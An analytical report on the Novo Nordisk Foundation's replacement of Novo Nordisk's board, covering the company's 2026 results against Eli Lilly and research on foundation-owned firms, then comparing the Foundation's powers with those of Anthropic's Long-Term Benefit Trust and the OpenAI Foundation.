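But the Foundation doesn't have to show this to anyone in particular. In practice it decides for itself what stability requires, because the minority shareholders' votes give them no right to enforce its articles, and "stable basis" is too vague for the Authority to use against a board that can point to a falling market share.

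## How the company has done since

Novo Nordisk cut its profit forecast three times in 2025, then raised its forecasts three times in 2026. A new weight-loss pill sold better than expected, and the workforce shrank by about 15%. But Eli Lilly grew much faster. Excluding one-off costs in both years, Novo Nordisk's operating profit was lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

### Staff, prices and deals

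The workforce fell from 78,400 in June 2025 to about 68,800 by February 2026, according to the outlook that Novo Nordisk (2026) published that month. The planned 9,000 job cuts alone would have left slightly more employees. By August the number had fallen to about 66,700.

In early November 2025, shortly before shareholders elected the new board, Novo Nordisk agreed with the US government to sell semaglutide at lower prices. The agreement also widened access to obesity drugs in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The company expected the agreement to directly reduce its global sales growth in 2026 by a low single-digit percentage. In the first quarter of 2026, its adjusted US sales fell by 11%, mainly because of lower prices, and its total adjusted sales fell by 4%.

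Novo Nordisk also tried to buy two other companies before the election. It lost the bidding for Metsera to Pfizer but agreed to buy Akero Therapeutics, which was developing a treatment for a fatty-liver disease called MASH. Novo Nordisk expected Akero's research costs to reduce its 2026 profit growth by about three percentage points, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

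The new board continued the move towards selling directly to patients, through NovoCare Pharmacy and telehealth companies. Sørensen told shareholders in March 2026 that the company needed to "meet patients where they are".

The finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, will leave at the end of 2026 after 27 years at the company. He has held the post since 2018, so he ran the finances throughout the expansion that Sørensen criticised. His successor, Luigi La Corte, comes from the skincare company Galderma. Hiring an outsider breaks with custom more than choosing Doustdar did. Knudsen will head the Lundbeck Foundation, another Danish enterprise foundation with a large stake in a drugmaker, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026).

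### The Wegovy pill

The Wegovy pill, which contains semaglutide like the injection, went on sale in the United States in January 2026. By mid-April, American patients were filling about 475,000 Wegovy prescriptions a week, more than 200,000 of them for the pill, according to Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2026 to 31 March 2026* (2026). That leaves at most 275,000 for the injection, about as many as in the summer of 2025. The pill therefore seems to have brought in new patients without taking many from the injection, though some of those patients might otherwise have chosen the injection.

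Weekly prescriptions for the Wegovy pill passed 265,000 in July. In the third quarter the pill earned DKK 5.39 billion, more than the 4.5 billion analysts had expected, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). About DKK 1.22 billion of that came from outside the United States. The company had launched the pill in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Germany by the end of September, and Mexico, Spain, France and Poland followed. It expects to sell the pill in more than 20 markets in 2027.

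The pill brings in much less money per prescription than the Wegovy injection used to. Its US sales for the quarter were about DKK 4.17 billion, or roughly $625 million. If Americans filled 265,000 prescriptions in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, that comes to around $180 per prescription. In 2025 the company charged patients who paid for themselves $499 a month for the injection. The $180 estimate is rough, because the weekly number of prescriptions probably changed during the quarter and wholesalers may have built up stocks, but it shows why a large rise in patients has produced only a modest rise in sales.

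The company also regained the lead among new patients. More than half of Americans starting a branded obesity drug now take some form of Wegovy, according to AktienCheck's *Novo-Nordisk-Aktie* (2026), which relied on the company's figures. This is encouraging for Novo Nordisk, because new patients' choices affect its share of the whole market only gradually.

### Other drugs

Novo Nordisk also introduced a stronger, 7.2 mg Wegovy injection in the United States in April and in Britain in June. Its *Financial report for the period January 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026* (2026) gives a mean weight loss of up to 20.7% for this dose and up to 16.6% for the pill. The higher dose brings semaglutide close to the results of Lilly's tirzepatide, but the figures come from separate trials, and "up to" indicates that Novo Nordisk calculated its own favourably.

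Ziltivekimab, an experimental drug for cardiovascular disease, missed the main goal of its large trial, ZEUS. The company also wrote down the value of monlunabant, an experimental obesity drug, by DKK 4.0 billion in the second quarter (Novo Nordisk, 2026).

CagriSema, the combination injection that disappointed investors in 2024, is due to go on sale in the United States in early 2027 if the FDA approves it. It would be a stronger product than the original Wegovy injection, but earlier trials give little reason to expect it to beat tirzepatide.

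### The forecasts for 2026

In February, in its first forecast under the new board, the company expected both sales and operating profit to fall by 5% to 13% because of lower US prices, tougher competition and the expiry of semaglutide patents in some countries. The table shows how the forecast changed. Each range applies to both adjusted sales and adjusted operating profit, at constant exchange rates.

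| Date in 2026 | Expected growth for the year | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | −13% to −5% | −9% |
| 6 May | −12% to −4% | −8% |
| 4 August | −6% to 0% | −3% |
| 4 November | −2% to +2% | 0% |

Novo Nordisk (2026) attributed the August increase to higher expected sales of GLP-1 drugs and gave the same reason in November. The February forecast already allowed for the pill's launch, so the company had underestimated demand for GLP-1 drugs. New managers also have a reason to start with a cautious forecast, since they get credit for beating it.

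"Adjusted" figures exclude certain large items that the company considers exceptional. The largest in 2026 was a $4.2 billion gain in the first quarter, when the company released money it had set aside for rebates under 340B, a US programme of drug discounts for hospitals and clinics that serve poorer patients. The adjusted figures also exclude major impairments, which are reductions in the book value of assets.

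### Two versions of the third quarter

In the third quarter of 2026, adjusted operating profit rose 27% at constant exchange rates, to DKK 31.7 billion. Reported operating profit fell 9%, to DKK 23.0 billion. The difference is DKK 8.7 billion of impairments, which EconoTimes' *Novo Nordisk Raises 2026 Outlook as Obesity Sales Climb 22%* (2026) breaks down into DKK 4.6 billion for ziltivekimab and DKK 4.1 billion for changes to the manufacturing network.

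Recording these losses used no cash, because the company had already spent the money on a drug that failed and on factories or equipment it now thinks are worth less. Leaving them out gives a better idea of how the business performed that quarter, but they are real losses. Together with those of the second quarter, they came to DKK 15 billion in six months.

The bigger problem with the 27% figure is that it is measured from the third quarter of 2025, which included about DKK 9 billion of restructuring costs, mostly for the job cuts. The company left these costs in when it calculated the growth in adjusted profit, but excluded the largest one-off costs from the later quarter. The last row of the table removes both the restructuring costs from 2025 and the impairments from 2026.

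| Operating profit, third quarter | 2025 (DKK billion) | 2026 (DKK billion) | Change in kroner | Change at constant exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 23.7 | 23.0 | −3% | −9% |
| Adjusted by the company | 23.7 | 31.7 | +34% | +27% |
| Without restructuring costs or impairments | 32.7 | 31.7 | −3% | about −8% |

On the fairest comparison, then, profit fell a little. The full-year forecast is also measured against a 2025 profit that restructuring costs had reduced. Those costs were about DKK 8 billion, and operating profit after them was DKK 127.7 billion, according to Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025* (2026). If adjusted profit is flat in 2026, as the midpoint of the November forecast implies, profit before restructuring costs will have fallen by about 6%.

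Net profit for the first nine months rose 14% to DKK 86.3 billion, as Notimerica's *Novo gana un 14% más hasta septiembre y eleva previsiones anuales* (2026) reported. But the released rebate money was worth more than DKK 25 billion before tax, over twice the net profit increase of about DKK 11 billion. In the third quarter alone, net profit fell 16%.

Third-quarter sales rose 4% at constant exchange rates, to DKK 79.2 billion. Sales of obesity drugs grew 22%, entirely because of the pill, while sales of the Wegovy injection fell 2% and those of diabetes drugs fell 5%. Diabetes drugs still brought in almost twice as much as obesity drugs, so their decline offset much of the gain.

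### Eli Lilly over the same period

Lilly's revenue rose 39% to $24.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026). Novo Nordisk's sales were about $11.9 billion at the exchange rate of early November. Sales of Mounjaro, Lilly's diabetes version of tirzepatide, rose 65% to $10.7 billion, according to *礼来第三季度营收243.97亿美元超预期，上调全年营收指引* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Mounjaro alone brought in almost as much as all of Novo Nordisk's diabetes and obesity drugs, which had combined sales of about $11.0 billion.

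Price cuts cannot explain the gap between the two companies. Lilly's prices fell 15% over the year, but its sales volume rose 53%, according to Who Reports Today's *Eli Lilly (LLY) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). Novo Nordisk also sold more at lower prices, but the extra volume did little more than make up for the cuts.

Both companies raised their forecasts for the year. In October, Lilly raised its revenue forecast by about $5.5 billion, to $91–92 billion, while in November Novo Nordisk still expected roughly no growth. Lilly's net income rose by 16%, more slowly than its revenue, partly because it recorded $4.2 billion of research costs from acquisitions.

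Lilly's share of the US market had passed 60% by early 2026. A comparison of the two companies from late November, *Eli-Lilly-Aktie gegen Novo-Nordisk-Aktie* (2026), put Novo Nordisk ahead in pills but behind in injections and drugs under development.

### Recovery or respite

Doustdar thinks investors underestimate how much patients want different kinds of obesity drug. In August he argued that pills and other new options would keep the market from becoming a winner-take-all contest with Lilly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo CEO says obesity market won’t be winner-take-all battle with Lilly* (2026). The pill's early sales support him, because many people evidently want a pill even though it produces less weight loss than the best injections. Novo Nordisk can sell to them without beating tirzepatide.

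Sceptics can point to nearly everything else the company sells. Its older injections are losing ground to Lilly's, and semaglutide lost patent protection in 2026 in countries including India, Canada and Brazil, where cheap generics can now compete. More countries will follow. The pill also contains semaglutide, so the company still depends on an ageing molecule. CagriSema might help, but it too contains semaglutide and is not yet on sale.

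The new board has not been a turning point for Novo Nordisk's share price. By the time the company named Doustdar, its Copenhagen shares had fallen from about 600 kroner after the CagriSema result to under 350. Its US-listed shares stood at $49.41 on 5 November 2025, nine days before the board election, according to iTiger's *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Trims Growth Outlook For Obesity Drugs*. Insider Monkey's *Novo Nordisk’s Growth Story Is Under Pressure as Eli Lilly Gains Ground* (2026) reported that at one point in 2026 they were more than 25% below their price at the start of the year. They rose by 4.5% on 4 November 2026, when the company raised its forecast for the third time.

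Novo Nordisk has found a second way into the obesity market and has stopped disappointing investors every few months. But it has not caught up with Lilly, and its underlying profit is not yet growing.

### How much the overhaul explains

The new board had little to do with the pill, which has done the most to improve the company's results. Novo Nordisk applied for European approval in September 2025, when Helge Lund was still chair, and launched the pill in America within about two months of the board's election, too soon for any new board to have developed, tested and won approval for a drug. The company had also acquired ziltivekimab and monlunabant years earlier, so it would be just as unfair to blame the new directors for those failures.

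The Foundation's changes of chief executive and board need separate assessments. The job cuts, the Akero purchase, the bid for Metsera and the US price agreement all came after Doustdar took over but before the new board was elected. The Foundation can claim some credit for them, since its pressure in the spring had led to Doustdar's appointment, but they are evidence for changing the chief executive, not the board.

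The job cuts probably saved a significant amount. The company planned to save DKK 8 billion a year, or about DKK 2 billion a quarter. Third-quarter profit excluding one-off costs fell by about DKK 1 billion, so it might have fallen by as much as DKK 3 billion without the cuts. That is an upper estimate, because the company intended to spend the savings on research and marketing.

The decisions most clearly made under the new board are the pill's US price and marketing, the order of launches elsewhere, the smaller manufacturing network and the change of finance chief. The pill's US launch went well. Americans had filled more than five million prescriptions for it by early August 2026, whereas the Wegovy injection ran short soon after its launch. Whoever arranged the pill's production capacity deserves part of the credit, and much of that work must have been done before November 2025.

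The write-down of the manufacturing network gives some support to Sørensen's complaint that the old board had expanded too far, but it isn't strong evidence. New leaders often write down their predecessors' investments early, when they can still blame their predecessors for the loss.

Sørensen told analysts that the two sides agreed on strategy and execution by October 2025. If that is true, the old board would probably have let Doustdar launch the pill in much the same way, which makes it harder to credit the new directors. The new board may still have helped by supporting him more firmly or making decisions faster, but we cannot tell that from the sales figures.

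To credit the board change with Novo Nordisk's results, one would need to know how the company would have done under the old directors with the same pill, prices and chief executive. The closest available evidence would be the company's internal launch plan from October 2025. If the new board changed the price, budget or timetable and sales then beat the plan, the board would have a good claim to part of the difference. Analysts' forecasts from before the election would be weaker evidence, because sales might have beaten them simply because the pill was more popular than expected.

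Lilly is a useful comparison because it sold to the same patients and faced the same pressure on prices. Its far faster growth suggests that the expanding market explains much of Novo Nordisk's improvement. But Lilly had better injections throughout, so the gap between the companies is weak evidence of the quality of either board. Novo Nordisk's lead in pills is more promising evidence of good management, though the familiar Wegovy name could also explain it.

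It would also help to compare Novo Nordisk with other drugmakers that suffered a similar collapse but kept their boards. Owners tend to replace directors after an unusually bad period, when some recovery often follows whatever they do. One company's first year is not enough evidence to separate that effect from the work of its new directors. So far, lower costs and a well-run launch can plausibly be credited to the change of chief executive, but replacing the board has produced no result that the old directors could not have achieved with the same pill.

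## What research on foundation-owned companies finds

Researchers, most of them in Denmark, have studied how foundations behave as owners across hundreds of companies, and the Novo case is unusual by their findings. Foundation-owned companies tend to keep their managers for a long time, and when foundations do react sharply, it is usually to losses. Novo Nordisk was still very profitable when the Foundation acted.

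### Why these companies ought to do badly

A company's managers may spend its money to suit themselves, which economists call an agency problem. The usual protection is an owner who profits from good management and so monitors them, backed by performance pay and the threat of a takeover. An enterprise foundation has no such owner. Its board members mostly elect one another and receive fixed fees, and no bidder can buy the company without their consent. Standard theory therefore predicts that nobody will control the managers properly.

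*Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) adds a second handicap, which is that a company that cannot raise money from the stock market may have to pass up good investments and grow more slowly. But an owner that never sells can wait longer for research or a factory to pay off.

It is unclear what motivates the foundations' board members. In a sample of Danish foundations, their average age was 64 and their average fee was about $13,600 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies received, so neither ambition nor money seems a good reason to work hard. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, suggest that board members come to see themselves as the founder's heirs and act as "virtual owners", taking pride in the company's success although they receive none of the profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a less clear example, because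 most of its board members own shares in the company.

### Profitability

Foundation-owned companies have mostly not performed as poorly as predicted. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, examined the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations did slightly better than the rest. Hansmann and Thomsen compared these results with later ones, using return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital.

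| Period | Widely held companies | Family-owned companies | Foundation-owned companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | 10.9% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| 1995–2002 | 9.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

In 2003–2008, the 109 foundation-owned companies studied had returns of 11.1%, compared with 12.7% for all listed Danish companies. None of the differences in any period was statistically significant. The foundation-owned companies' returns varied less.

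These comparisons may overstate the performance of foundation-owned companies. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the data, while foundations generally refuse to sell. A company short of capital may also fund only its best projects, which raises its average return but lowers its total profit.

The newest evidence is more favourable. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) matched each foundation-owned company with others of similar size in the same industry, using data on 296 listed companies worldwide from 2001 to 2020. Annual profit before interest, tax and depreciation averaged 12.1% of total assets at the foundation-owned companies and 10.0% at the others. After adjustment for other differences between the companies, the gap was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points. It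 was wider in the life sciences, perhaps because patients and doctors cannot easily judge a medicine's quality and so prefer a seller with less reason to exploit them.

That last result must depend on few companies, because the sample had only 97 foundation-owned companies across all industries. Novo Nordisk was probably one of them. It did extremely well in those years, and the paper cites it as an example of the model's success.

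Founders may also choose this form of ownership for companies that are already strong. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could predict profits that far ahead. They also found better results where the foundation had taken over more than 45 years ago. But the sample would not include foundations whose companies had since failed, so survivorship bias may explain some of the older foundations' advantage.

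Much of this research comes from Copenhagen Business School, which has ties to the Foundation. Thomsen is "Novo Nordisk Foundation Professor" there, according to Sanders and Thomsen's *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective*. He disclosed a grant from the Foundation in the 2025 paper, which nine other organisations, most of them foundations, also funded. Sørensen is an adjunct professor at the school's Center for Corporate Governance, according to Novo Nordisk's *Lars Rebien Sørensen*. The same centre originally funded Hansmann and Thomsen's project. The researchers also publish results that don't favour foundations, so there is no obvious sign of bias. Still, a replication by people without these ties would be more useful than another study from the same group.

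### Survival, debt and changes of management

Foundation-owned companies borrow less and last longer. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. Shareholders' capital financed 52% of the foundation-owned companies' assets, compared with 42% for the others. Among large companies of similar size and profitability, the difference was eight percentage points.

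Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, compared with 10% for other companies. This comparison favours foundations, because founders typically hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, and weak companies have usually closed by then. The researchers therefore also compared only companies that had reached 30. By the age of 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone, compared with 80% of the rest. Low debt probably helps explain the difference. But foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family-owned ones to close or merge in a given year, so any patient owner may do about as well.

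Foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 and others 0.46 on a broader index of long-term behaviour, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers investment, employment and financing. That difference is very small, given that patience is the main advantage claimed for foundation owners.

Managers in foundation-owned companies were less likely to leave than those at other companies, once the researchers adjusted for the number of managers each company had. After a loss, however, departures rose more sharply at foundation-owned companies than at others, especially family firms, where the owner may have to dismiss a relative. This difference in the response to losses disappeared among large companies.

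Hansmann and Thomsen found that about 6.5% of chief executives at foundation-owned companies left each year, compared with roughly 8% to 17% in the American studies they cite. That implies an average of about 15 years in the job. At Novo Nordisk, Sørensen was chief executive for 16 years and Jørgensen for less than nine.

### Managerial distance

The foundations included in these averages differ greatly. Some have the same board members as the company, who therefore monitor themselves. Others have their own board, staff and offices. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called this separation "managerial distance" and expected companies to do better when the foundation's board could look at them from outside, as an owner would.

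The 2018 version of their work uses data from 2003 to 2008 on 110 Danish companies in which a foundation held most of the votes. It measures the idea with an index that gives a company one point for each of six features. The table shows the average return on assets (here, profit before interest and tax as a percentage of total assets) for companies without and with each feature.

| Feature that earns a point | Return without it | Return with it |
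|---|---|---|
| No more than two people sit on both boards | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside investors own some shares, which are not listed | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Outside investors own some shares, which are listed | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| The foundation owns more than one company | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| The foundation and the company have different addresses | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| The foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose | 4.0% | 5.4% |

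The highest possible score is five, because a company's outside shares cannot be both listed and unlisted. Some features have little to do with distance in the ordinary sense. Listing counts because the board can see from the share price how outsiders value the company, and charitable giving counts because a board that wants money to give away has a reason to care about profit.

Companies with a score of zero or one earned about 3% on their assets, while those with a score of five earned 12.6%. After Hansmann and Thomsen controlled for size, age, industry and year, each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average return is 5%.

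Higher scores also went with more frequent changes of chief executive. Each additional point was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of a change in a given year, and the link seemed stronger when profits were low. Distance may improve results this way, since people who don't work alongside a manager may find it easier to dismiss him. But the calculation covers 343 company-years, which at the usual rate would include only about two dozen changes, and the data do not separate dismissals from retirements.

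### Why the correlation may mislead

Profit could lead to a high score, rather than the reverse. A successful company can list its shares more easily, and its dividends can pay for separate offices and further acquisitions. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated companies' scores for 1998 and found that they predicted profitability in 2003–2008, while profitability in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. The test supports their view, but they acknowledge that one year's profit is a poor measure of a company's success.

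Their weakest result matters most for a foundation thinking of changing its governance. When they compared each company with itself over time, the effect of the index fell from 1.1 points to 0.06. They put little weight on this because governance hardly changed in those years, so the test had little variation to measure. That is reasonable, but it also means they have no good evidence that a company becomes more profitable when its foundation becomes more distant from it, or less profitable when the foundation becomes closer.

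Two other findings fit the theory badly. Companies whose foundation employed its own chief executive earned 2.8 percentage points less, although having one should make the foundation more independent. Listed companies had much higher returns in the table, but when Schröder and Thomsen later matched listed and unlisted foundation-owned companies by size and industry, the listed ones earned 3.4 points less.

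### The Foundation's score before and after November 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation appears to earn all five points. Novo Nordisk's shares are listed. The Foundation also controls Novonesis and has its own offices in Hellerup, away from Novo Nordisk's headquarters in Bagsværd. Its articles allow grants for general scientific, humanitarian and social purposes, though a strict reader might withhold that point because most of the charitable purposes they name are medical.

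The score did not change when Sørensen became the company's chair, because the index allows two people to sit on both boards. Nobody did before November 2025, and one person did afterwards. In a finer breakdown, the change looks like an improvement. Companies with no overlap between the boards earned 3.5%, while those where up to a quarter of the foundation's board also sat on the company's board earned 9.4%. Hansmann and Thomsen attribute this to one or two shared members keeping the foundation informed. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation was already well informed through its representatives on the company's board.

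Applying the index to Novo Nordisk is somewhat circular, because the company probably helped create the pattern it would be used to confirm. Only 5% of the observations, or about five companies, had the top score, and Novo Nordisk was very probably one of them. Figures in Thomsen's 2016 case study put its return on assets at 19% to 24% from 2005 to 2008.

The index counts shared members without regard to their positions, so it does not capture what was unusual in November. A shared chair scores the same as a shared ordinary director, although a shared chair reduces the distance between the boards far more.

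According to the case study, the chair and vice chair of Novo Nordisk both sat on the holding company's board in 2016, so the company's leadership was closer to its owner than the later principle of an independent chair would allow. But only one person, an employee representative, sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The later move to have the same person chair both boards was a much bigger step than these ties.

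Danish law has restricted shared chairs before, in banking. After 1988, many savings banks became companies controlled by foundations, and the law required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board as well. Of 17 such banks, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor supervision by the foundations. In 2011 parliament dropped the requirement and barred the chair of such a bank from also chairing its foundation, Hansmann and Thomsen report. The rule applies only to banks, so it did not prevent Sørensen from holding both posts, but it shows that Danish legislators thought the combination dangerous enough to forbid in banks.

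### Whether foundations restrain their companies

Refusing to sell the company is one way foundations clearly give up money. A buyer would often pay more than the market price, and a foundation that turns down the offer loses the difference. Refusing protects the company's independence but does not limit what it makes or how hard it competes.

Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs than others after the 2008 financial crisis, though the result was statistically weak. Foundation-owned companies were also more likely to publish a purpose beyond profit, and earlier work by the same researchers found that they had better environmental and social ratings. But publishing a purpose requires no sacrifice, and the companies in the 2025 study were more profitable than their peers, so these findings don't show what a foundation would do if it had to choose between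 good conduct and profit.

Novo Nordisk came closer to a real sacrifice in its insulin pricing. According to Thomsen's case study, the company had a policy of offering human insulin in the world's least developed countries (48 in 2014) for no more than 20% of the average Western price. It made essentially no profit on these sales, but they gave it a foothold in markets that might grow. Its managers generally believed that responsible behaviour benefited the company in the long run, so they did not think even this policy went against its interests.

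Nordisk, the older of the two insulin makers that formed the group, is a stricter example. It was meant to sell at cost, and scientists sat on its foundation's board without pay. Its competitor, Novo, eventually became much larger, though other things may explain that, including Novo's move into industrial enzymes. Patients increasingly bought from Novo rather than from the company whose foundation had held it back on price.

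Thomsen writes elsewhere that these foundations typically combine business with philanthropy but put the business first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has read its own articles the same way. None of the main studies tested whether a foundation had ever made its company withdraw a profitable product, or stay out of a market, because of harm to others. Such cases may exist, but averages of profit, debt and survival would not reveal them.

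### How unusual the Novo case is

Most companies in these studies are very different from Novo Nordisk. Half of those in the 2018 index study had fewer than about 260 employees, and only 13% of the observations came from listed companies. The studies also measure poor performance by low profits or losses, whereas Novo Nordisk's profit was still growing in the first half of 2025. The Foundation reacted to lost market share and a falling share price, behaving more like an ordinary investor than one would expect from the research. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen similarly wrote that foundations normally give managers more leeway.

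The group had dismissed senior people before. The 2016 case study lists three it had recently fired, including Kåre Schultz, the second-in-command at Novo Nordisk, and Eivind Kolding, the newly appointed chief executive of the holding company. The change of board was much more unusual, as were the job cuts that the Foundation supported. In 2016 Thomsen could still describe near-lifetime employment as the general rule for ordinary staff. He also thought the company's strong values might protect it from the overconfidence that comes with success, but Sørensen's later complaint about overexpansion suggests that they did not.

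Thomsen wrote in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation ownership must be combined with exceptional leadership and robust governance. The Foundation's supporters could cite this in favour of replacing a weak board, and its critics against giving the new chair two jobs.

The most pointed criticism from within Denmark's foundations came in June 2026 from Majken Schultz, a professor at Copenhagen Business School who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, the brewer's controlling owner. The headline of Kongskov (2026), *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, quotes her as saying she would never do what Sørensen did. The case confirmed her view that her own foundation should go in the opposite direction. She has an interest in presenting Carlsberg's model as better, and she was not facing a crisis like Novo Nordisk's. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences also appoints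 the Carlsberg Foundation's entire board, so the foundation answers to outsiders in a way that Sørensen's does not.

Schultz wanted the company's board to understand its market and the foundation to have advisers ready for a crisis. She did not argue that a foundation should stay passive, and she said that if it had "red lines", it was important that the company understood them.

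## How the bodies above Anthropic and OpenAI differ from the Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can stop the release of an AI model it considers unsafe. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has no right to block a drug's release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appears to have no right to block a model's, so both have to work through the directors they choose. None of the three has a clearly stated power to stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new model.

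Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the new share structure, in which the Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

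The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that began as OpenAI in 2015. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. They agreed not to oppose the plan, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

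| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A stable basis for the business, and charity | Helping Anthropic balance profit with the public good | Ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity; on safety, the company's directors may consider nothing else |
| Directors | Elects and removes 8 of 12 | Elects and removes a majority (4 of 7 seats) | Appoints all of them and can remove them |
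| Veto | Only over changes to the company's articles | None over training or releases, by Anthropic's description | Can halt releases; the conditions do not name training runs |
| Financial interest | 28% of the capital | None | A large stake |
| Information and staff | Its own staff, and people on the company's board | Advance notice of some actions; advises the company's leaders | An observer at all board meetings; free use of the company's staff and models |
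| Who can overrule or change it | Nobody on ordinary decisions; the authorities must approve new articles | Founders and employees acting together | Its own board can give up control; attorneys general can go to court |

### Purpose

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles list the drug business before charity, so its board can defend almost any step that makes the company more competitive. OpenAI's rules do the most to put mission ahead of business. The operating company shares the non-profit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, benefits all of humanity. On safety and security questions, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

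Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters against the restructuring, called this rule a "silver lining", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. But the rule applies only once somebody decides that a question is about safety, and a launch date could count as either safety or business. Directors could also disagree about what the mission requires. A director who believed humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached general intelligence first could vote for a risky release while thinking only of the mission.

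Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic does not rank these three in its description. It describes the Trust's job similarly, as helping to ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly.

Anthropic's stated purpose includes developing AI. If the Trust wanted the company to stop doing so permanently, it would have to argue that stopping was a form of responsible development. A pause of a few months would fit the wording of the purpose more easily. The Novo Nordisk Foundation would similarly have to explain how withdrawing a profitable drug gave the company a stable basis.

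### Choosing and removing directors

The OpenAI Foundation has the most complete appointment power of the three. As long as it keeps its special shares, it alone appoints the operating company's directors. It can also remove them, but the California memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointments, so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director. Even if they can, the OpenAI Foundation would choose the replacement.

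The weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is that many of the same people may sit on the boards of both the non-profit and the company. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two members of the non-profit's board, including the chair of its safety committee, who did not serve on the company's board. All the others may serve on both and must take annual training on their separate duties, but they would still be judging their own decisions. At Novo Nordisk, Sørensen is the only person on both boards, and even that required an exception to the Foundation's principles.

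Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. He overstated his case, since the non-profit's board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But his doubt is reasonable if most of the people who exercise that control also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has responded by signing commitments that keep the chair of the safety committee off the company's board and require most of the company's directors to be independent of management.

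Anthropic's Trust gained its board seats in stages, as certain dates passed and the company met funding milestones, and it now controls four of the seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), listed the directors in early October. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

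While the seat was empty, the board had three directors from each side, so the Trust's appointees could not outvote the others. Under the company charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

Anthropic's seven co-founders control the elections for the board seats that the Trust does not fill. A company they jointly own holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That percentage stays the same however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The Trust's right to elect directors does not depend on the number of shares either. Novo Holdings, by contrast, could lose its majority if Novo Nordisk issued an enormous number of new B shares.

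The Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement to have an independent committee for nominating directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the managers the Trust is meant to supervise, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, and only one group will stand for election each year. If this applies to the Trust's own directors, the Trust will no longer be able to replace them all at a single election and will have to use its power of removal.

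### Blocking a release or a training run

A body that can only appoint directors has to find people who agree with it, and those people have legal duties of their own. A body with a veto can stop a decision without the directors' agreement, but it cannot make the company do anything else.

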